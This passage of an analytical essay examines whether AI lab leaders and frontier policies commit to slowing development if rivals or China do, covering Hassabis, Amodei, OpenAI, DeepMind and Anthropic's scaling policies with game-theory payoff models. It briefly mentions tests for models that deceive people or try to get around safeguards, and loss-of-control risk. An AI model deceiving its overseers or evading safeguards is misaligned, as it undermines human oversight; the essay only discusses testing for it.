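In March 2022 Hassabis, then chief executive of Google-owned DeepMind, described a pause that would depend on the technology and not on rivals. In an episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, the presenter Hannah Fry asked him whether the company had a responsibility to stop at any point. "Potentially," he said. He expected a "gray zone" before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person. One sign of it might be an AI that came up with a new scientific theory. At that stage, he said, it might be best to stop improving the systems and study them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and couldn't do. He thought AGI could arrive within a decade or two.

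### The refusal in 2023

A year later, in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Hassabis didn't sign it, and neither did Altman or Amodei. In *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis published in March 2026, Mallaby reports the reasons Hassabis later gave for not signing.

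Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month pause would not have helped. Only the people who signed the letter would have stopped, which was "no use because you need the whole world to pause, including China". He also asked who would have monitored it. A long pause, he argued, could have made things worse. Companies would keep building better chips and data centres during a ten-year moratorium, so when it ended a programmer in a garage might have the power of a data centre. The race was already "insane", but it had only a few leading players, who all knew each other, and after a moratorium it might have far more.

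Universal participation would answer only some of this. The pause would still lack a monitor, and the argument about chips would still apply unless the pause covered chips too. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. But it offered no way to check compliance or bring China in.

Hassabis did take the danger seriously. Two months after the letter, he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told Mallaby that he suspected the risk was significant.

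### Davos, January 2026

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, and Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab. He still held that title on 20 January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him during the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in building bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other major AI company in the world was prepared to pause too.

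"I think so," he said. He had long wanted an international version of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of countries fund together. The world's best researchers would take the final steps to AGI there jointly, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

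He made two milder remarks at around the same time. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that shortages of memory chips were holding AI back and that it might be a good thing that progress wasn't faster. That is a preference remark, and he didn't say what Google would do. On a panel at Davos, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than he was predicting, but that this "would require some coordination". Amodei, who was also on the panel, agreed about the pace and named China as the obstacle. Hassabis's panel remark is also a preference remark, but it includes a reason for not acting on the preference.

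Hassabis's answer to Chang is one step higher on the scale, at conditional willingness. It is a weak example, because Chang asked what Hassabis would advocate rather than what Google DeepMind would do. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the head of a lab could sincerely advocate a pause for everyone and still want to cheat once it had begun. A more revealing question would have been whether Google would stay stopped if all its rivals had stopped and it could get ahead by resuming.

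The answer also left most of the terms open:

- **Who has to join.** Chang asked about companies and Hassabis answered with the whole world. If Chinese labs have only a 20% chance of pausing, the chance that everyone pauses is at most 20%, however willing the American labs are.
- **What has to stop.** Chang's pause covered the development of bigger models. A CERN for AI would keep working towards AGI, and a world that agreed only on minimum standards might not stop anything.
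- **How long it lasts.** Hassabis gave no figure at Davos. In a talk at Stanford that May, which McDowell (2026) published, he guessed that AGI might have arrived ten years later if researchers had built it in a CERN-like institution from the start.
- **Who checks.** Hassabis had raised this problem himself when he explained why he didn't sign the letter, and he did not return to it in his answer to Chang.

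### What had changed

Hassabis gave the need for the whole world to take part as a reason to refuse in 2023 and as a qualification to his yes in 2026. The two answers are consistent. When he was asked to sign the letter, he had no reason to think that China or his main competitors would stop, whereas Chang told him to assume that the other companies were willing. A player in an assurance game would refuse in the first case and agree in the second without changing his mind. Signing would also have tied Hassabis to a particular demand that he could be seen to break within weeks, which an interview answer didn't do.

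He also thought AGI had come closer, and by 2026 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. His answer to Chang mentioned a "threshold moment", which sounds a lot like the gray zone of 2022. He may have favoured a late pause all along and thought 2023 was too early, although the objections he described to Mallaby were mostly not about timing.

His view of the danger seems to have changed less. He had called the risk significant when discussing 2023, and at Davos he described technical safety as a very tractable problem if researchers had enough time. He also didn't sound more hopeful about getting everyone to join. In the same Bloomberg interview, he put Chinese companies perhaps only six months behind the frontier, according to Stellar Moments' summary, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026).

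A less flattering explanation is that Hassabis's answer changed because Google's interests did. A freeze at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 would have left OpenAI ahead of Google. By January 2026 Google's Gemini 3 models had brought it back towards the top of the rankings, so a freeze would have suited it better. But Hassabis was still raising the possibility of a slowdown in July 2026, when Google was struggling again. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its June launch date and was months late by August. A company that has fallen behind may also want its rivals to slow down, but then self-interest would explain any answer he gave, so it can't explain why this one changed. The difference in the question is enough to explain most of the change.

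### Wright's objection

AI safety advocates applauded the answer online, and the Stop the AI Race campaign has claimed credit for prompting it. Wright was less impressed, calling the answer "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected all the other players to agree any time soon.

He is right that a conditional promise commits a speaker to little if the speaker doubts the condition will be met. Someone who thinks the condition has a 2% chance of being met sees only a 2% chance of having to keep the promise. Hassabis also cast doubt on the condition almost as soon as he had accepted the idea, and someone who waits for the whole world to act can't start a slowdown.

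The best reply is that he still made a concession. He could have told Chang that a pause was a bad idea even if everyone joined, as his argument about chips suggested. By saying yes, he reduced his public case against a pause to the lack of international agreement, a practical problem that people can work on. He also gave interviewers an answer to cite when they question the heads of other labs. An easy promise becomes harder as its condition gets closer to being met, so someone who didn't mean it would have good reason not to work toward that condition. Hassabis's later efforts to bring it about are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the answer itself.

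### The standards body

At Davos, Hassabis fell back on his relationships with other lab leaders, saying he was on good terms with nearly all of them and pointing to work with Anthropic on safety and security. By May he was arguing that this wouldn't be enough. In the Stanford talk he called the race a prisoners' dilemma, in which a lab that takes extra time to make something safer loses ground to a defector. He wanted some form of government involvement to change that. If he meant the term strictly, reassurance between lab leaders could never work. He may have meant it loosely, since he also said that nobody wanted a catastrophe and that he still had hope for cooperation.

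On 14 July 2026, while still chief executive, Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under federal supervision and is funded by them. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, and he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

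The body would set benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier lab. At first these labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the situation became serious enough, the body could take further steps, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary".

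That clause is the plan's only mention of a slowdown. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* went further in its headline, which gave the referee "the power to hit pause". Coordinating could mean issuing orders or chairing a meeting. Hassabis didn't specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what would trigger it, or what would happen to a lab that refused.

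Without that clause, the plan would do little to slow development. In the voluntary stage, a lab could decline to take part. Even if every lab waited the full 30 days, releases would come a month later but at the same rate, because training could continue during the tests. Compulsory tests would have more force, since a lab whose model failed would lose American sales until it fixed the problem. But it could still use that model internally, including to build the next one. Hidden progress of this kind brings back the prisoner's dilemma in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei's rival proposal, for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, was tougher, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted, but labs could still use blocked models internally.

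The body could still help a later slowdown by giving the labs a permanent place to negotiate and a technical staff that could learn to inspect them. This would partly answer Hassabis's question about who would monitor a pause. To confirm that a lab had slowed down, though, the staff would need to see its training runs and use of computing power as well as its finished models.

China is the harder problem, because American market rules can't stop a Chinese lab from training a model at home. Kellerman pointed out in *AI – Who Must Lead?* that Hassabis had proposed an entirely American initiative, not an international regulator. Hassabis did want the tests to apply to frontier models from any country, and he hoped the initiative would lead to shared international standards. But in January he had said that a pause by the West alone would be no use. Either he had come to think that a slowdown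 among American labs was worth something, or the slowdown in his plan still depended on an agreement with China, which the plan did nothing directly to secure.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, quickly endorsed the proposal, Fortune (2026) reported, and Altman called it thoughtful. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. But a company can support safety tests without wanting to slow down, so Hassabis could learn little from these endorsements about who would join a pause.

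On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Peers wrote in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had in practice already been running the lab day to day. Hassabis may therefore have had limited power to stop work on Gemini even before the change, and he was chair when he endorsed slowing down in September. A rival wanting to know whether Google would keep to a pause would have to ask Pichai.

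## Dario Amodei: slower, if China can be held to it

Amodei shared the Davos panel with Hassabis in January 2026. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated it. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer, while Hassabis's estimate was five to ten. When Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines."

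Amodei returned to the subject a few minutes later, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. He asked why, if his own forecast was right, the industry couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline. "Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes. Amodei said no, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement in which both sides slowed down. But if the United States didn't sell China the chips, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

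Minton Beddoes closed the session by suggesting that everyone should hope for slower progress. In the transcript, Hassabis answers that he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world, and she replies, "Well, you guys could do something about that." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes the answer to Amodei instead.

### A race inside a race

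In Amodei's answer, American labs race each other and together race China. He thought the labs could settle their own race by talking, but that settling the one with China would take either an agreement each side could enforce or a shortage of chips on the Chinese side.

The first payoff table for two labs can show how one race depends on the other. Suppose both labs slow down. If something also holds China back, each rates the outcome 4, as before. If China carries on at full speed, each rates it only 1, because they have lost ground and much of the danger remains. The other payoffs stay the same. If c is the probability that something holds China back, slowing together is worth 4c + (1 − c), or 1 + 3c. The value of c decides which game the labs are in:

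- Above 2/3, slowing together is worth more than the 3 points for racing alone, so the labs are in an assurance game.
- Between 1/3 and 2/3, slowing together is worth between 2 and 3 points, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Below 1/3, both prefer mutual racing and have nothing to negotiate.

Even in the assurance game, a lab should slow only if c × p is more than 2/3, where c is the chance that something holds China back and p is the chance that the lab's American rival slows. If c is 80%, the lab must be at least 83% sure that its rival will slow.

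Amodei's reasoning is therefore coherent. A lab leader who expects China to race can sincerely refuse to slow down alongside a domestic competitor, then agree once China can't get chips. Amodei's confidence about Hassabis makes sense only if he thought the labs would be in an assurance game. Transformer called the leaders' position a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. That is also true of an assurance game.

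Even if China were not a factor, the labs would still face the original game, in which each has to be two-thirds sure that the other will slow down.

### Whether Amodei and Hassabis could have worked it out

Nobody could fully test Amodei's confidence at the time, because it was conditional on China being unable to buy American chips, and the Trump administration favoured selling them. As long as the administration held that position, continued racing between the labs would not prove him wrong.

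Amodei offered no terms on the panel, but he and Hassabis could have drafted an agreement that would take effect only if the chip sales stopped, much like an assurance contract. Drafting it would have shown whether they agreed on what to slow, for how long and who would check compliance. Competition law was an obstacle, but American companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement.

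Amodei also left out OpenAI and xAI when he said "me and Demis". Even if China were not a factor and he had no doubts about Hassabis, he would still have needed enough confidence in both companies.

Amodei's remark may have been more useful to the labs it left out, because he vouched for a competitor by name instead of casting doubt on one. If Altman had believed him about both Google and Anthropic, xAI would have been the only American rival to worry about. But Amodei vouched for what the two labs would do after American policy changed, so Altman had no reason to expect either to slow down before then.

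The labs also had reasons to race that were unrelated to China. Amodei told the panel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and that it rose as the models became more capable. A lab growing that fast gives up a lot by slowing down while an American competitor carries on.

Amodei was less confident about voluntary cooperation in his writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published later that month, he predicted that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risk of AI systems acting against human wishes. He worried most about the least responsible companies, and wrote of this risk that "the only solution is legislation". In February, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported his view that a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in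 charge of the technology's future. A private settlement with Hassabis would have been a decision by just such a group. By September, he had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some useful forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. His writing suggests that his earlier remarks had made the race between the labs sound too easy to settle.

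### How far the labs could have slowed without China

The American labs could have delayed their work by as much as their lead over China without being overtaken. If the lead was six months, as Hassabis had estimated, and both countries' labs were advancing at the same speed, stopping for six months or working at half speed for a year would have used up the whole lead. A three-month delay for safety work would have used half of it.

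Three months isn't much, but agreeing on it would have tested whether the labs could cooperate. It needed OpenAI and xAI to take part, but didn't need a treaty or a change in chip policy.

Amodei was wishing for far more than that. Going from two years, the long end of his forecast, to five, the short end of Hassabis's, means a three-year delay. Suppose the American labs have 24 months of work left at their current speed, and the Chinese labs, six months behind, have 30. If the Americans take 60 months instead, the Chinese labs must also take at least 60 to keep them from finishing first. Something would have to halve the Chinese labs' speed for five years, and even then the United States would have no lead left at the end.

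Chip controls seem unlikely to do that. Anthropic later published two scenarios for 2028, The Decoder reported. In the favourable one, the United States closes the gaps in its controls on chips and cloud computing and cracks down on distillation (training one model on another's answers). This gives it a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese labs reach near-parity. Even a 24-month lead is a year short of the delay Amodei wanted, although the controls might also slow China's progress from then on. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that denying authoritarian countries chips could slow them by no more than a few years, because they would eventually build their own.

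*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, gives a more optimistic estimate. Parrack agrees that the US leads in research by only a few months, but thinks its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The Chinese lab would then progress at about 53% of the American lab's speed, close to the half speed in the example.

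The American labs could then use some of their lead to work on safety and still match China's pace with a fraction of their computing power. But Parrack wrote in October 2026, when AI was doing more of the research than in January, so computing power counted for more. The advantage also matters less if Chinese labs can copy American work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder.

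If Parrack is even roughly right, China was a weaker reason for rejecting Minton Beddoes's suggestion than Amodei made it sound. It was a good reason not to wait five years, but it didn't rule out a delay of a few months.

### From "untenable" to a verified slowdown

Amodei was more pessimistic in the January essay than he had been on stage. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he argued, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop, given the technology's economic and military value and with no real way to enforce a halt.

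He did see a path to "a slight moderation". Democracies would deny their rivals chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, then use some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully, while staying far enough ahead to win comfortably. The slowdown he had in mind was therefore shorter than the lead itself. Industry standards and regulation would manage the race between the democracies' own companies. He also thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, if clearer evidence of danger appeared.

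In a February 2026 interview with the New York Times, Amodei was open to slowing down together with China if each side could verify that the other had done so. This is compatible with the essay, since someone can accept a deal in principle while doubting that anybody could enforce it. But the emphasis matters, because people who hear that verification is the obstacle, rather than that China would never stop, can try to develop ways of inspecting data centres and training runs and bring Amodei the results.

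On the scale used earlier, Amodei's wish for Hassabis's timeline was a preference remark, and his openness to a verified slowdown was conditional willingness. For that openness to count as a conditional commitment, he would have had to specify what Anthropic would stop doing and what evidence about China he would accept.

In November, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and it can be built safely. A verified pause that included China would address only the first, so by then a trustworthy agreement with China might have persuaded him to go slower but probably not to stop. Hassabis, by contrast, had said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if everyone joined.

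### Two conditions compared

| | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The whole world, at least on minimum standards | China, unless chip controls hold it back |
| How to enforce it | Raised the question about the 2023 letter but left it open at Davos | A verified agreement or a denial of chips |
| What he offered meanwhile | Good relations with other labs, and from July a plan for an American standards body | Support for chip controls and for laws requiring companies to disclose risks |

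Neither man offered to slow his own lab in the meantime. The main difference is that the American government could do much to meet Amodei's condition alone, by restricting exports, whereas Hassabis's required every country with a serious AI industry to agree.

This makes Amodei's offer easier to take up but weaker evidence that he would slow down. A lab that intended to race would also want its Chinese competitors to go without chips. Anthropic was already campaigning for controls on national security grounds. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Opponents of regulation also invoked Chinese competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, urged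 President Trump to win "the AI war", and how the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety rules, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. A chief executive's warnings about China therefore give a rival very little evidence of whether that executive would slow down.

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever they were based, and Chhabra said no other frontier company had done this. Giving up those customers is evidence that Anthropic's concern about China was sincere. But a company can fear China and still want to go as fast as possible, perhaps because of that fear.

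A determined racer would be less likely to adopt Amodei's plan to use the lead for safety work than the rest of his position. He didn't say how many months Anthropic would give up, or how large a lead would be enough.

### Whether chip controls make an agreement harder

Amodei wanted to deny China chips but was also willing to slow down alongside it. The first aim may undermine the second, because China could reasonably see an offer to slow down from a country withholding chips as an attempt to keep it in second place. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

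Controls could make China either more or less willing to slow down. With the payoffs from the first table, China needs to be two-thirds sure that the United States will slow before it does the same. Suppose a shortage of chips lowers China's payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, and its payoff when both race from 2 to 1. If a joint slowdown is still worth 4 to China, it now needs to be only one-third sure. But if the agreement leaves the controls in place and fixes China's position behind the United States, a joint slowdown might be worth only 2.5, and China would again need to be two-thirds sure. If a joint slowdown is worth 2 or less, China has no reason to slow down even if it is certain that the United States will.

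Without controls, China may be strongly tempted to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank sceptical of AI arms control, argues that because China is behind, it gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. If so, making it harder for China to race in secret would make its promise to slow down more believable.

The export controls would encourage an agreement most if China could get them lifted by slowing down, and they give China no reason to slow down if they stay in place either way. Amodei ruled out lifting them in return for a slowdown, or came close to it. In a footnote to the January essay, he wrote that refusing to sell chips would be right even if powerful AI were much further away, and in November he still wanted to keep the export controls while seeking coordination with China.

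Beijing's response to his September essay fits the objection. In it, he asked Washington to withhold chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's government dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This is only weak evidence for the objection, since Beijing might also have rejected a slowdown without chip controls. The dispute did not stop all cooperation, as the White House moved that same month to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents.

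Amodei's best reply is that chip controls don't need China's consent. If an agreement is very unlikely anyway, making it slightly less likely does little harm, and a longer lead lets the American labs slow down on their own. This is a good argument if an enforceable agreement was as unlikely as he thought in January. It gets weaker as verification improves, because the controls could then spoil an agreement that had a better chance of happening.

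It also depends on the labs using the extra time to slow down, and chip controls don't require that. The labs could equally use the time to get further ahead, and China would have good reason to expect that. Amodei could have answered this doubt by promising, for example, that Anthropic would delay its next model by three months if Washington stopped the chip sales and the other American labs made the same delay.

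## Company policies that tie restraint to what rivals do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published policies with passages that make their restraint depend on what other developers do. A written policy gives a company less room to be vague than an interview, where a lab leader can leave open what would count as other labs slowing down and who would decide. How far such a passage binds a company depends on what triggers it, who judges whether that has happened, how long the restraint lasts and what consequences the company faces if it doesn't comply.

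Most of these passages are about safeguards rather than speed. A requirement to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready slows a lab down only if the model is finished before the safeguards are.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

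This was a bigger offer than Hassabis or Amodei made at Davos, because OpenAI promised to stop competing with a single rival, which wouldn't have to slow down. The promise might not have delayed AGI, since the rival would have gained OpenAI's help, but it would have eased the pressure to skimp on safety.

By January 2026 the trigger was arguably close. Amodei forecast at Davos that AI would, within one to two years, go beyond the charter's definition of AGI, which is systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI had shared that forecast and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, it would have had to think about helping its closest competitor. But it could have replied that Anthropic's values or safety practices fell short, or that OpenAI was just as close to AGI. The promise is easiest to avoid keeping in a tight race, when it is most needed, because no lab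 is clearly about to finish first.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the new principles OpenAI published that April don't mention stepping aside for anyone (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI may have let the promise lapse without announcing it.

### Permission to loosen

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or to keep developing. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

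OpenAI attached four conditions to such an adjustment. It would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after receiving recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

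Google DeepMind had published a similar passage two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. DeepMind said that some protections do much less good unless every lab with comparable models adopts them. It described these protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same, but it didn't promise to adopt them once others had.

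In their spoken offers, the leaders say they would respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own. OpenAI's clause instead covers the case where a rival is lax, and it allows OpenAI to become less strict in response.

### How one careless lab releases the others

Suppose labs A, B and C each test new models for 12 weeks before release, for a total of 36 weeks. A then cuts its testing to 2 weeks. If B and C have rules that don't depend on A, the total falls to 26. If their rules let them test for only one week longer than the least careful rival, and both do so, they test for 3 weeks each and the total falls to 8. A's cut removes 10 weeks directly and allows B and C to drop another 18, while both can still truthfully claim to be more careful than A.

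It may not help if C waits until two rivals have loosened their restraints before loosening its own. If A loosens first, that allows B to do the same, which then allows C to.

When a company ties its restraint to what rivals do, one careless rival is enough to weaken it, so the danger grows with the number of rivals. If each of five rivals has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

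A policy that lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival does can also deter the rival from going first. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer is less tempted to race alone if its rival is certain to respond quickly. OpenAI's clause is a weak deterrent because it says only that the company "may" respond. A developer that doesn't care about safety also has little reason to worry about OpenAI lowering its safeguards.

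A lab that matches its rivals follows both conditions, so the outcome depends on where everyone starts. Suppose the three labs each test for 2 weeks and promise to test for 12 if the other two do. None has a reason to go first, so they stay at 2 weeks unless they move together. Under the downward rule, they start at 12 weeks and stay there until one of them cuts its testing. Until then, a clause like OpenAI's keeps more restraint in place than a remark like "we would slow down if the others did".

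How much harm B and C do by loosening their safeguards depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help making a weapon will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Once A has released such a model, the safeguards at B and C prevent much less, so loosening them adds little risk.

Loss of control is different because each lab's models could cause a disaster by themselves. If a careful lab has a 1% chance of causing one and a careless lab has an independent 5% chance, the total risk is about 6%.

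| Careless labs | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| One | 6.9% |
| Two | 10.7% |
| Three | 14.3% |

The third lab to loosen its protections against loss of control adds nearly as much danger as the first. If OpenAI honestly applied its own condition about overall risk, it could relax some protections against misuse after a rival's careless release, but hardly any against loss of control.

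### Anthropic replaces its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. This commitment applied regardless of what rivals did.

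The first version of the promise, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote also let the company lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI later adopted a similar clause. Anthropic had also dropped a smaller promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to this when the company released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025.

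On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for thinking that the old structure no longer worked:

- The company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
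- Governments had acted slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, so there was little prospect of rules that bound everyone.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report called the level of security needed to stop the most capable states' hackers "currently not possible".

The new policy also argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

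Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, connects the two.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
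| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has sped up AI research enough to roughly double the overall pace of progress.

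Amodei's January essay did not say how much of a lead he would give up for safety. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead partly answers this. Anthropic would give up its lead until the lead was no longer significant, though the policy gives no figure in months. The promise that applies when the field is careful is an upward condition with the highest possible participation threshold, since every close competitor must qualify.

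Neither promise applies if Anthropic has one careless rival close behind or ahead of it, even if all the others are careful. That is the situation most people have in mind when they talk about an AI race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which does not commit it to pausing.

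The appendix also requires Anthropic to assess its rivals' models and safety arguments from outside. This is harder than judging whether its own models have passed a threshold, which Anthropic had already found it couldn't always do. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information. Because its promises require "clear" or "strong" evidence, uncertainty usually leaves the company free to continue.

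### Judges and penalties

The table sets out how the four policies compare.

| | Trigger | Judge | Duration | Place on the four-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | A careful project is close to building AGI first | No outside judge | No end date | Conditional willingness, with an unusually large offer |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Not stated | None, since it makes an existing unilateral promise easier to withdraw |
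| Anthropic's appendix | Anthropic is far ahead, or all close competitors are careful | Anthropic's leadership | Until the safety argument is strong enough, the lead shrinks or Anthropic matches its competitors | Between conditional willingness and conditional commitment |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Other labs adopt similar protections | No outside judge | Not stated | Conditional willingness at most |

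Anthropic's appendix comes closest to a conditional commitment because it describes both the condition and the action, but an outsider couldn't prove that the condition had been met. Anthropic's procedures partly make up for this. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other developers' AI poses anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The report must then compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic must publicly explain any decision to continue because of its rivals, though it can redact the details.

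None of the four passages carries a penalty other than embarrassment. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines for those that don't follow it. But Anthropic addresses such laws partly through a separate compliance document, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose, so breaking a promise about rivals in the voluntary policies probably wouldn't lead to a fine.

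### Whether a lone promise is worth making

The 0 in the first payoff table reflects Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. That number was an assumption, and Gan's model gives some reason to doubt it, since one lab slowing alone in the model still made catastrophe noticeably less likely. Anthropic would answer that a lab that falls behind also loses influence over safety research and law. This could be true, but a lab that wanted to keep racing would make the same argument, and Anthropic hasn't shown that the lost influence would outweigh the direct benefit of slowing down.

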